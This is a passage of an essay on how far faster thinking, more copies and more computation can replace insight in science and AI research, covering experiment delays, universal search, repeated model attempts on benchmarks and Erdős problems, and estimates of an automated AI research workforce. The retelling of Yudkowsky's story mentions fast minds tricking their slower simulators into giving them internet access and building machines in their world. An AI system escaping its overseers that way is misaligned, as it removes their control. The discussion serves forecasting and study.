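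### Waiting for experiments

In physics and biology, the Babylonian would soon need to make observations. In *Thinkism*, an essay from about 2008, the technology writer Kevin Kelly used the title word for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was attacking a scenario in which an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design proteins in a few more, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build more advanced ones. Kelly imagined that people recognise the first smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

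Kelly's reason was that experiments take calendar time. To find out how cells age, biologists have to wait for them to age, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, but researchers still have to check them against real cells, which takes time. Kelly expected AI to accelerate discovery, perhaps significantly, but he denied that the results would be instant.

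Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Take a project that lasts 100 days, of which the researchers spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for experiments. If they think ten times faster, the thinking takes 9 days and the whole project takes 19, so it is only about five times faster. If they think infinitely fast, the thinking takes no time at all, but the project still takes 10 days. So if a tenth of a project is waiting, no amount of speed can make it more than ten times faster. In general, if *w* is the share of the original time spent waiting and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes, then

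speed-up of the whole project = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Thinking becomes faster by | 1% waiting | 10% waiting | 50% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.2 times | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 50 times | 9.2 times | 1.98 times |
| A million times | just under 100 times | just under 10 times | just under 2 times |
| Infinitely | 100 times | 10 times | 2 times |

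If a tenth of the time is spent waiting, making thought a million times faster instead of a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than a day. But a tenfold gain would fit a decade of research into a year, so Kelly's conclusion that "you can relax" doesn't follow from the delay. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to a later essay by Kelly, makes a similar point.

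*There are no free lunches* concedes that explosive growth is hard to expect because the physical world is slow, but argues that even steady growth could outpace people's ability to keep track of it. It also argues that processing power does not make a system intelligent, though extra power might make an already reasonably general system superintelligent.

The calculation assumes that the researchers run the same experiments in the same order, which a fast mind doesn't have to do. While it waits for one result, it can work on a hundred other projects, so the limit applies to how soon each project finishes, not to how many are under way. It can also run experiments side by side. The computer engineer Jeff Hawkins objected to the intelligence explosion on the grounds that a machine needs training and experience, which take time. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections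 and replies, answers that a machine could spread billions of copies across the internet and share what each one learned. That would help a great deal if the machine needs a lot of experience, but not if it needs to know what a drug does to someone after ten years, because running a thousand trials at once doesn't make any of them finish sooner. If the design of the next trial depends on the results, the wait is a serial bottleneck, a step that extra workers cannot shorten.

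A reader of Kelly's essay suggested simulation as a way round the wait for real-world experiments, but admitted that it wouldn't cover everything. Scientists increasingly use "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, and experimenting on such a model is a kind of thinking. Kelly had already pointed out that somebody must test the model in real time. But a model that passes its tests can replace many later experiments, so the wait might come mostly at the beginning. How many it can replace depends on how accurate it is beyond the cases people tested.

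### Physics from a falling apple

A fast mind could also get round the delay by learning more from each observation. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much more that might be. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, and the flickering stops for ten years. They work out that the message is a flat picture of objects in a space with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. They use the next picture to test their theories of how those objects move, and the third makes them revise those theories substantially. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

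The pictures turn out to be frames of a video from slow-witted aliens who are simulating the human world. Humans eventually trick the aliens into giving them internet access and build machines in the aliens' world. This takes half a billion years of human time but three days of alien time, so the humans are about sixty billion times faster.

The moral of Yudkowsky's story was that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepted the theoretical limit that one more bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But he thought this limit was far beyond anything the people in his story achieved, and reaching it would mean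 checking every computable hypothesis, which takes infinite computing power. Below the limit, more thinking can replace some of the data.

The story does not test speed alone, however. Its humans are faster than the aliens, but they are also cleverer than we are, and there are billions of them. They had also learned calculus, statistics and how to test theories before the first star flickered, in a world full of things to observe. A mind that had only ever seen the pictures would have none of this knowledge.

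In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim about the apple. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, those frames might well be enough to guess that there are solid objects in three dimensions. A third would show that movement can speed up. After that, each frame adds less, and the machine could have predicted almost everything in the 21st from the first 20.

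More frames would not help much with gravity, because a webcam cannot detect the attraction between small objects. Newton's theory implies that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. In ten seconds, the attraction would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre, roughly a dozen times the width of a hydrogen atom. titotal's figure for this distance is ten times smaller, apparently because of a mistake in dividing by the apple's mass, but no webcam could detect either movement.

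On this evidence, mutual attraction looks like a rather bad theory, because it needs an unseen object, the Earth, some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. General relativity looks even worse, since the observations that favoured it over Newton's theory were a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and the slight bending of starlight near the sun. The pictures of an apple and some grass that titotal invited readers to study were computer graphics, made by programs that contained no law of gravity.

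Some readers thought titotal had underestimated how much could be learned from the pictures. Light bends in the water drops on the apple, they argued, and a clever enough mind might work out electromagnetism from the behaviour of light, and then relativity. Others argued that a program simulating relativity would be quite short, so a machine that prioritised simple theories would reach it early. But many other short programs also fit three frames of video, and the machine would still have to work out that there is a camera, what it is attached to and how its sensor turns light into numbers.

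The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the machine would have relativity under consideration, but titotal took this to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. A fast enough mind that listed every simple theory would have relativity on the list. But it could not tell which theory was true without evidence that distinguished between them, and thinking longer about the apple would not provide that evidence. To measure the attraction between two balls in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Titotal pointed out that an experiment like that has to be done deliberately.

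A machine that had read about Cavendish would not need to repeat his work, and titotal granted that no real AI would have as little information as the one with the webcam. Such a machine could also ask for a heavy ball and a balance instead of another thousand frames. In the 100-day project, if better planning cut the waiting from ten days to two, the maximum gain from speed would rise from tenfold to fiftyfold.

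## When computing power replaces insight

Calculation could not have replaced Cavendish's measurement, but many other problems need no measurement because the problem statement already determines the answer. Sudokus are like this, and so are most unproved conjectures in mathematics. Computing power can in principle replace insight completely for such problems, and mathematicians have worked out roughly how much is needed.

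### Trying every answer

The crudest method is exhaustive search, or brute force, which tries every possible answer until one works. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Efficiency Theory*, points out that no algorithm is easier to discover, understand or write, yet it gives exact answers to hard problems that people often solve only approximately. He defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force.

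One of Yampolskiy's examples describes a pair of 87-digit numbers in two ways, first by printing them and then as the two factors of a 174-digit number, which he also prints. A reader given only the second description would have to factor the long number to find the pair. Dividing it by every smaller number in turn would take about 10^61 years at 10^18 divisions a second. Mathematicians found the factors with far better methods, and anyone can check them with a single multiplication.

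A computer could also play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game. Hutter thought there might be enough matter in the universe to build a machine that does this, but probably not enough to build one for the board game Go.

Brute force could even produce science, in a sense. A few lines of code can list every possible text in order of length, and the list will eventually include every proof and theory that anyone could write down, including the wrong ones. Hutter remarks that a library of all possible books contains no information. It is easy to include the right answer in such a list, but reaching it and recognising it take a great deal of computation.

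### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a method that searches through programs instead of answers. This can help a lot, because a short program may print a very long answer, such as the ten million identical digits discussed earlier.

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces the idea with two programs, either of which might solve a problem. If nobody knows which is faster, a computer can run both side by side at half speed and stop as soon as one succeeds. It will take at most twice as long as the better program would have taken alone. Levin's search does this with every possible program:

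1. Write all programs in binary, and give a program of *l* bits a share of 2^(−*l*) of the computer's time. A 10-bit program gets one step in 1,024, and an 11-bit program gets half of that.
2. Run them all, a little at a time.
3. When a program prints something, check whether it solves the problem. Most programs print nonsense or never finish.
4. Stop at the first answer that passes.

If some program *p* of *l* bits solves the problem, then

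search time ≤ 2^*l* × (running time of *p* + time to check its answer)

This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the best one, even if nobody knows which one that is. A simpler version numbers the programs and runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second step that remains, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program 10 then gets one step in 1,024, so if it needs a million steps, the whole search takes about a billion.

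Only the check in this procedure depends on the problem. It has to be fast, because the computer may repeat it an enormous number of times. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that the method suits problems like factoring, where a known calculation quickly confirms an answer. It doesn't suit multiplying two large tables of numbers, where checking the result by the obvious method takes as long as working it out.

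Levin's search could find the program that Bostrom's poodles had to be given, without a genius to copy, as long as a quick test could tell a program that does brilliant work from one that doesn't. Such tests exist for factors and formal proofs, but nobody has one for a good theory of history or a sound business plan.

### What ten bits cost

The factor 2^*l* is the problem. Suppose trying a program takes a single step and a machine tries 10^18 programs a second, roughly the rate at which the largest scientific supercomputers do arithmetic. The table shows how long this machine, and one a thousand times faster, would take to try every program of a given length.

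| Length of the program | 10^18 trials a second | 10^21 trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | about a second | about a millisecond |
| 80 bits | two weeks | 20 minutes |
| 100 bits | 40,000 years | 40 years |
| 110 bits | 41 million years | 41,000 years |
| 120 bits | 42 billion years | 42 million years |

A thousandfold speed-up lets the search cover programs about ten bits longer in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024. It cuts a 40,000-year search to 40 years, but if the program is 110 bits long instead of 100, the search takes about 40,000 years again. Even 100 bits is only about twelve typed characters.

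Real programs also take more than one step to run. Levin proposed a measure of difficulty that adds a program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time, so ten more bits of length add as much difficulty as running for 1,024 times as long. By this measure, a 100-bit program that needs a million steps is about as hard to find as a 120-bit program that needs one step.

The same arithmetic shows how much computation a little knowledge can save. Suppose 60 of the 100 bits form a routine that the computer found while solving an earlier problem, and it can now call that routine by a 10-bit name. The program shrinks to 50 bits, and the search that would have taken 40,000 years takes about a millisecond. According to Hutter, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built the first practical versions of universal search in much this way. He chose the programming language carefully, trained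 the search on problems of increasing difficulty and reused routines from the easier ones. *The New AI* also describes searches that adjust each program's probability after solving a problem. These methods save computing power by storing what earlier searches found, which is at least a primitive sort of insight.

### Hutter's algorithm and AIXI

In 2002 Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by 2^*l*. His algorithm handles any exactly specified problem, even if answers can't be checked quickly. It spends 10% of its time listing proofs to find those showing that a program is correct and finishes within some time limit. It spends another 10% calculating which of those limits is lowest for the given input, and 80% running the program that currently looks fastest. It takes at most five times as long as the fastest program that has such a proof, plus some extra terms.

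Hutter gives the example of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, which takes about 2*n*^3 steps by the standard method. Nobody knew whether a method exists that takes only about *n*^2 log *n*. If such a method and a proof of it both exist, Hutter's algorithm will take at most five times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even if no mathematician ever discovers it.

But the extra terms include a fixed number of steps that grows as 2^*l*, where *l* is the proof's length in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, that number has more than 300 digits. Hutter called the constants "tremendous" and offered the result partly as a warning to colleagues who ignore constants. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) claims a simpler algorithm without this fixed term. Its running time is at most the fastest program's proven time limit multiplied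 by roughly the square of the proof's length. By Hutter's count, checking a proof one already has takes about that square in steps. Finding the proof by listing candidates means checking up to 2^(*l*+1) of them, so the claim looks too good unless the exponential time is counted somewhere else.

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, applies the same approach to acting in an unknown world. Before each action it would do the following:

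1. Take every program that reproduces everything the agent has observed so far.
2. Give a program of *l* bits a weight of 2^(−*l*), so that simple explanations count for more.
3. For each possible plan, let every program predict the reward, and average the predictions by weight.
4. Carry out the first action of the best plan.

AIXI starts with no knowledge of physics, psychology or strategy. It would learn all of these by discarding programs that make wrong predictions. It has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, but no computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will ever finish.

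Hutter therefore also described a version with limits on time and length. It considers only programs of up to *l* bits that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn, runs each for at most *t* steps, and follows the one with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits, and Hutter gives its computing time as roughly *t* × 2^*l*. Even with a limit of 100 bits, the computation would take tens of thousands of years on the supercomputer above. For a limit of a million bits, which is less than the size of a photograph on a phone, 2^*l* has about 300,000 digits.

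Calling this success without understanding is a little misleading. The search itself would need no understanding, but if it ever finished, the winning program might well contain an accurate model of the world.

### Why more calculation often stops helping

Universal methods keep improving with more computing power because they consider every possibility. Practical algorithms finish because they skip nearly all possibilities, which is also why they tend to level off as Hutter described.

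Once a program has found the best straight line through points that lie on a curve, a million times more calculation will give the same line, because the program considers only straight lines. A program that improves a design through small changes stops when no small change helps, even if a much better design exists that differs in twenty ways at once. If a program uses a faulty score to choose among its own answers, giving it more answers to choose from makes it better at finding ones that score well only because of the fault.

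A narrow search takes little computation but soon runs out of improvements to find among its candidates, while a search wide enough to contain every solution takes exponentially long. The useful methods lie between these extremes and depend on good guesses about where to look.

### Extra attempts and the checker

Modern AI systems search by making many attempts, each guided by what the system learned in training. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

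1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a probability *p* of one in a hundred of succeeding, a hundred independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If *p* is one in a million, that chance falls to about one in ten thousand. Extra attempts can therefore compensate well for a moderate lack of ability, but they barely help when the lack is severe.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much search a program can replace with training. He trained programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and varied how far they searched before each move. Ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search during play. Both use computing power, but training happens once and makes the program better at choosing which moves to examine, while the search must be repeated every turn.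 Hex also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program always gets feedback on whether a line of play worked.

The next difficulty is identifying the successful attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a language model up to 250 attempts at repairing each of a set of real software faults. The share it repaired at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. This was a real gain because automatic tests could show which repairs worked. On tasks without such tests, the researchers had to choose an answer by majority vote or by another model's scores. The model had often produced a correct answer, but neither method could reliably find it, so the benefit of more attempts levelled off after a few hundred.

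Even with perfect marking, the gains from repetition can run out. In an early test on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% in each of two runs. The runs solved partly different problems, so their combined score was 17%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. On the wider set, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs of various models, including 32 of GPT-5. Together they had solved 165 of 290 problems (57%), and Epoch AI estimated that even unlimited further runs would probably solve less than 70%. That ceiling applied to the models of the time, and a better model can solve problems that its predecessors would have kept failing.

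A developer can also use the checker during training. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This is close to the universal search that changes its probabilities after each success. If training raises the chance of solving some type of problem from one in a thousand to one in two, it saves about nine bits of search each time that type comes up again.

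*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) examines how much of the gain from reinforcement learning is new ability. The trained models did better than the originals when each had one attempt at a problem, but with a great many attempts the originals solved as many problems or more. This suggests that training mostly made rare successes common, by doing in advance the search that the originals did through repeated attempts. The models date from early 2025, and much longer training may do more.

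### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles Chollet built, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must explore, guess the goal and plan, and human testers can solve all of the games. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, in two ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7%, for about $26,000, and 99.9%, for about $19,000.

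The difference lay in the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. The foundation ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

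| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, the cheapest run had the best score, presumably because a player that has worked out the rules wastes fewer moves, and every move costs money. If computing power were replacing insight, the expensive runs should have scored higher. With the Provider Adapter, which let Astra keep what it had already worked out, it scored 96.7% even at the no-reasoning setting, far above its best Standard result. Keeping that earlier work improved its score more than extra reasoning did.

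Memory doesn't explain everything, though. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly treats this as the fair comparison between the two. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retained reasoning and condensed histories had tripled Sol's scores. Better memory therefore helped both models, but Astra was much stronger than Sol without it.

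Astra's moves also don't look like brute force. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, and found that brute-force approaches still do. Astra kept compact, algebra-like notes on where objects were and what each control did.

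However, counting actions does not measure how much a player calculates between them. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. Those programs search through possible moves with little computation because Astra had already worked out the rules they needed. I'd call that insight followed by brute calculation, although training had supplied the general skill of writing such programs.

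### Open problems on a budget

The games' designers know the solutions, so a stricter test uses problems that nobody has solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This is close to what Levin's search requires, which is a hard problem and a reliable checker.

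Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, in attempts that cost $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000.

They then spent more on Astra, less systematically. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total at over $220,000 and the number of problems solved at five. That is about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the benchmark run, for two and a half times as many solutions. This comparison slightly overstates what the extra attempts achieved, because the benchmark run had accidentally allowed Astra nearly twice the intended budget and had already produced a third solution, for $405, that did not count.

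The pattern of successes is more informative than the total:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra solved two problems on every attempt, so repetition added nothing. It solved two others once in three attempts, and there repetition clearly helped. On most of the rest, it failed every time, in 172 attempts altogether. If those attempts had averaged even a 2% chance of success, there would have been only about a 3% chance of them all failing. The true average may be 1%, in which case a few hundred more attempts might well produce a solution, or it may be practically zero.

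Astra could not have found these proofs by blind search. Even a Lean proof of ten short lines is about 3,000 bits long, and $300 pays for only a negligible fraction of 2^3,000 trials. Its guesses must have been vastly better than chance, because it had been trained on existing mathematics. It could also consult a library of 476,000 papers, though an earlier study on other conjectures had found that access to the library made no difference to accuracy.

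It is harder to say whether Astra added new insight to what it had learned. Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, is to find how closely whole numbers can be packed if no two groups of them may have the same sum. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture by building a series of matrices and turning them into sets of numbers packed more tightly than he thought possible. Its six solutions to problem 74 appear to contain three different arguments. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by an overlooked small change to a known method, and that experts may need a long time to tell such a change from a new idea.

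These problems are at least harder than the ones AI solved at the start of the year. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao noted that AI's successes were mostly on obscure questions that few people had seriously tried. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that he thought automated methods did well there because they scale easily to a long list of neglected problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* puts the success rate at 1% to 2% in a database of such attempts. Trying every problem on the list and keeping the solutions that work is also a kind of brute force, applied to the choice of problem.

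By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of the solutions were in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. So some problems that remained unsolved after repeated attempts in the summer were solved within weeks. OpenAI may have had a better model, or it may have spent far more on each problem, but outsiders can't tell which without knowing the cost and the number of failures.

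### Proofs longer than anyone can read

Where search does replace human insight, the results may be correct but hard to understand. In April 2026, mathematicians at Carnegie Mellon University settled an open question in Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, they combined code written by language models, formal proof checking, and SAT solvers, which search systematically for a way to make a set of logical conditions true. The SAT solving was the part closest to exhaustive search, but people still had to turn the question into a form the solvers could handle.

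A much larger case came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed that every step is valid. The checkers can't confirm that the theorem at the top of the file correctly states the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to check that themselves.

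According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler part of mathematics. One step of that proof fails for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in them. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, says he doesn't understand the proof yet but expects to be convinced because the computer accepted it.

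Formal proofs are long partly because they spell out what mathematicians would simply cite. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May, its argument took 18 pages, but a Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep result that the paper could cite in a sentence. Once a theorem has been proved and stored, later proofs can cite it by name, just as a program can call the 60-bit routine by its 10-bit name.

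Missing library results may not account for all of it, because Alpöge's machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical language is over 250,000 pages long. Hours after his announcement, another mathematician released a rival 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's proof, and it may contain a mistake.

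## Trading speed, numbers and ability in AI research

Researchers usually have to train an AI system to find out whether a new training method works, whereas a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. Training takes time and compute, and a self-improving system would have to do the same kind of research. AI research is also a good test of how far speed and resources can replace ability, because a company can add researchers, speed them up, find better ones or buy more chips for their experiments.

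### What a tenfold gain might buy

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has guessed at an exchange rate. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers a company whose AI systems already do all of its AI research, about as well as the best humans. As they find better algorithms, the company's effective compute grows, meaning that it gets results that would previously have taken more hardware. Greenblatt thinks each tenfold gain might buy all of the following:

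- 3 times as many copies of the AI researcher
- 1.25 times the speed
- about 1.2 standard deviations of ability

Standard deviations measure how far someone is from the average. In a profession of two million people whose abilities follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average ranks about 300,000th. Someone three standard deviations above average ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above is roughly as able as the best person in the profession.

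Greenblatt's median guess is that the company would make a millionfold gain in the first year after AI takes over the research.

| | At the start | After six tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50 times | 200 times |
| Copies multiplied by speed | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability | About the 10th best human AI researcher | About 6 standard deviations above the best human |

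Greenblatt rounded up these figures. Tripling six times gives a factor of 729, and multiplying by 1.25 six times gives about 3.8, so the exact result is closer to 15 million copies at 190 times human speed, or 2.8 billion human equivalents. The starting speed of 50 also includes more than faster thought. He multiplies 5 for faster thought, 3 for working all hours, 2 for better coordination and 2 for handing easier steps to cheaper models, which gives 60, and then rounds down to 50.

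The AI researchers' ability would be about eleven standard deviations above the middle of that profession. Someone six above would be the best person across 500 Earths, and someone seven above would be the best across 400,000. Greenblatt suspects that human variation ends somewhere between seven and nine.

The figure of 1.2 comes mostly from exams. GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5 and scored 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations higher, depending on the exam. Three later OpenAI models, each with perhaps ten times the effective compute of the one before, each improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics. But Greenblatt estimated 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold gain using a Go program's progress during training, and 2 to 6 using the correlation between brain size and IQ. Over six tenfold gains, these estimates imply a total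 improvement of about 6 to 36 standard deviations.

Greenblatt describes the post as more speculative and confusing than his usual writing, and says the estimate has "huge error bars". Exam results are also weak evidence about research, where nobody has written the questions in advance. Even if ability rises this much, further gains may soon stop being useful in some fields. He expects them to remain useful for a while in AI research, because the best researchers at AI companies seem to achieve much more than typical ones.

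### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies to explore how much faster research would go with such a workforce. All three use the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
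| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Typical of a leading AI company | The usual mixture at such a company | All among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research, because workers who think 50 times faster would do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

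SlowCorp would presumably achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, because it has 50 times as much time and a much larger and more able staff. By the same reasoning, it should make algorithmic progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about twenty times. Anyone who thinks that slowing researchers down 50 times would be crippling but speeding them up 50 times would make little difference needs to explain why.

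Greenblatt and Lifland concede several possible explanations. A week is an awkwardly short time for people to do anything, so going from a week to a year may help more than going from a year to 50 years. SlowCorp also loses its outstanding researchers, while AutomatedCorp only gets more of them, and a handful may be enough.

Another explanation is that companies already balance spending on staff against spending on chips. Similarly, a farmer with a hundred times less water will grow much less wheat, but a hundred times more water won't help much on the same land. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the compute used for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years and researchers kept finding uses for it. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and are no better than typical researchers. For them, an ordinary human company would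 be rather like AutomatedCorp. He argues that the two steps should have similar effects unless there is some reason to think that human researchers happen to be near the point where extra speed stops helping.

The aliens are a good answer to anyone who assumes that human speed is special, but they don't fully address the objection about chips. One reader pointed out that AI companies developed their methods around the present ratio of researchers to compute. If SlowCorp had always had 625,000 chips per researcher, it would have automated far more of its experiments, so it might do much better than a normal company suddenly forced to work this way. In that case, the SlowCorp example overstates how much slowness hinders research, and the estimate for AutomatedCorp is too high.

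### Why fifty people do less than fifty times the work

Greenblatt and Lifland gave AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff but made SlowCorp only 5 times smaller, because researchers who work side by side often duplicate each other's efforts. Economists usually write this penalty as an exponent:

research output = (number of researchers)^λ

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of self-improvement, calls λ (lambda) the "stepping-on-toes parameter". Doubling the staff doubles the output when λ is 1 and increases it by less when λ is below 1.

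With an exponent of 0.7, 50 times as many researchers produce about 15 times as much. With an exponent of 0.3, they produce only about 3 times as much. The companies' sizes roughly fit an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Each step then multiplies output by about three, although the first multiplies the number of employees by 5 and the second by 50.

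A faster researcher avoids this penalty. Someone who thinks 50 times faster can do the work of 50 people without duplicating anything, as long as she isn't waiting for an experiment. Making the existing staff 50 times faster is therefore worth about three times as much as hiring 50 times as many people if the exponent is 0.7, and about fifteen times as much if it is 0.3. So it matters that Greenblatt's million human equivalents consist of 20,000 researchers working at 50 times human speed.

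In his conversion, the six tenfold gains multiply the number of copies by 729. This raises output about a hundredfold if the exponent is 0.7, but only sevenfold if it is 0.3. Speed increases less than fourfold in the same year, yet at the lower exponent it contributes more than half as much as all the extra copies. A fixed exponent also implies that adding staff always helps at least a little, whereas the economist Philip Trammell has considered a ceiling on what parallel work can add.

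### Counting better researchers as more researchers

Greater ability is harder to put into this formula. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, converts it into the number of extra researchers who would have the same effect. In his example, which uses made-up but plausible numbers, making every researcher one standard deviation better helps as much as tripling their number, and either change makes progress 1.5 times faster. He assumes that each further standard deviation speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5.

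By these numbers, ability could matter most in Greenblatt's year. The gain of 7.2 standard deviations in ability would make progress about 19 times faster, as would having roughly 2,700 times the staff. The extra copies would make it 11 times faster, and the extra speed up to 4 times faster. This is only an illustration, since it combines two sets of guesses.

One objection is that some discoveries may need an exceptional person. At Davidson's illustrative rate, 243 average researchers would equal the best person in a field of two million. That might be true for testing known ideas, but if an average researcher has practically no chance of thinking of a new one, 243 of them won't have much chance either. Similarly, when GPT-6 Astra attempted Erdős's problems, repetition helped only with those it had some real chance of solving.

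Davidson accepts that a "super-genius" might outperform any number of average researchers. He instead estimates how many average researchers would match someone slightly better, then repeats the comparison from that higher level. He admits that it is unrealistic to convert ability into extra copies and then to treat extra copies as useful without limit. He hopes these errors roughly cancel out, because most of the imaginary copies in his model represent greater ability, which may well remain useful after real copies have stopped helping.

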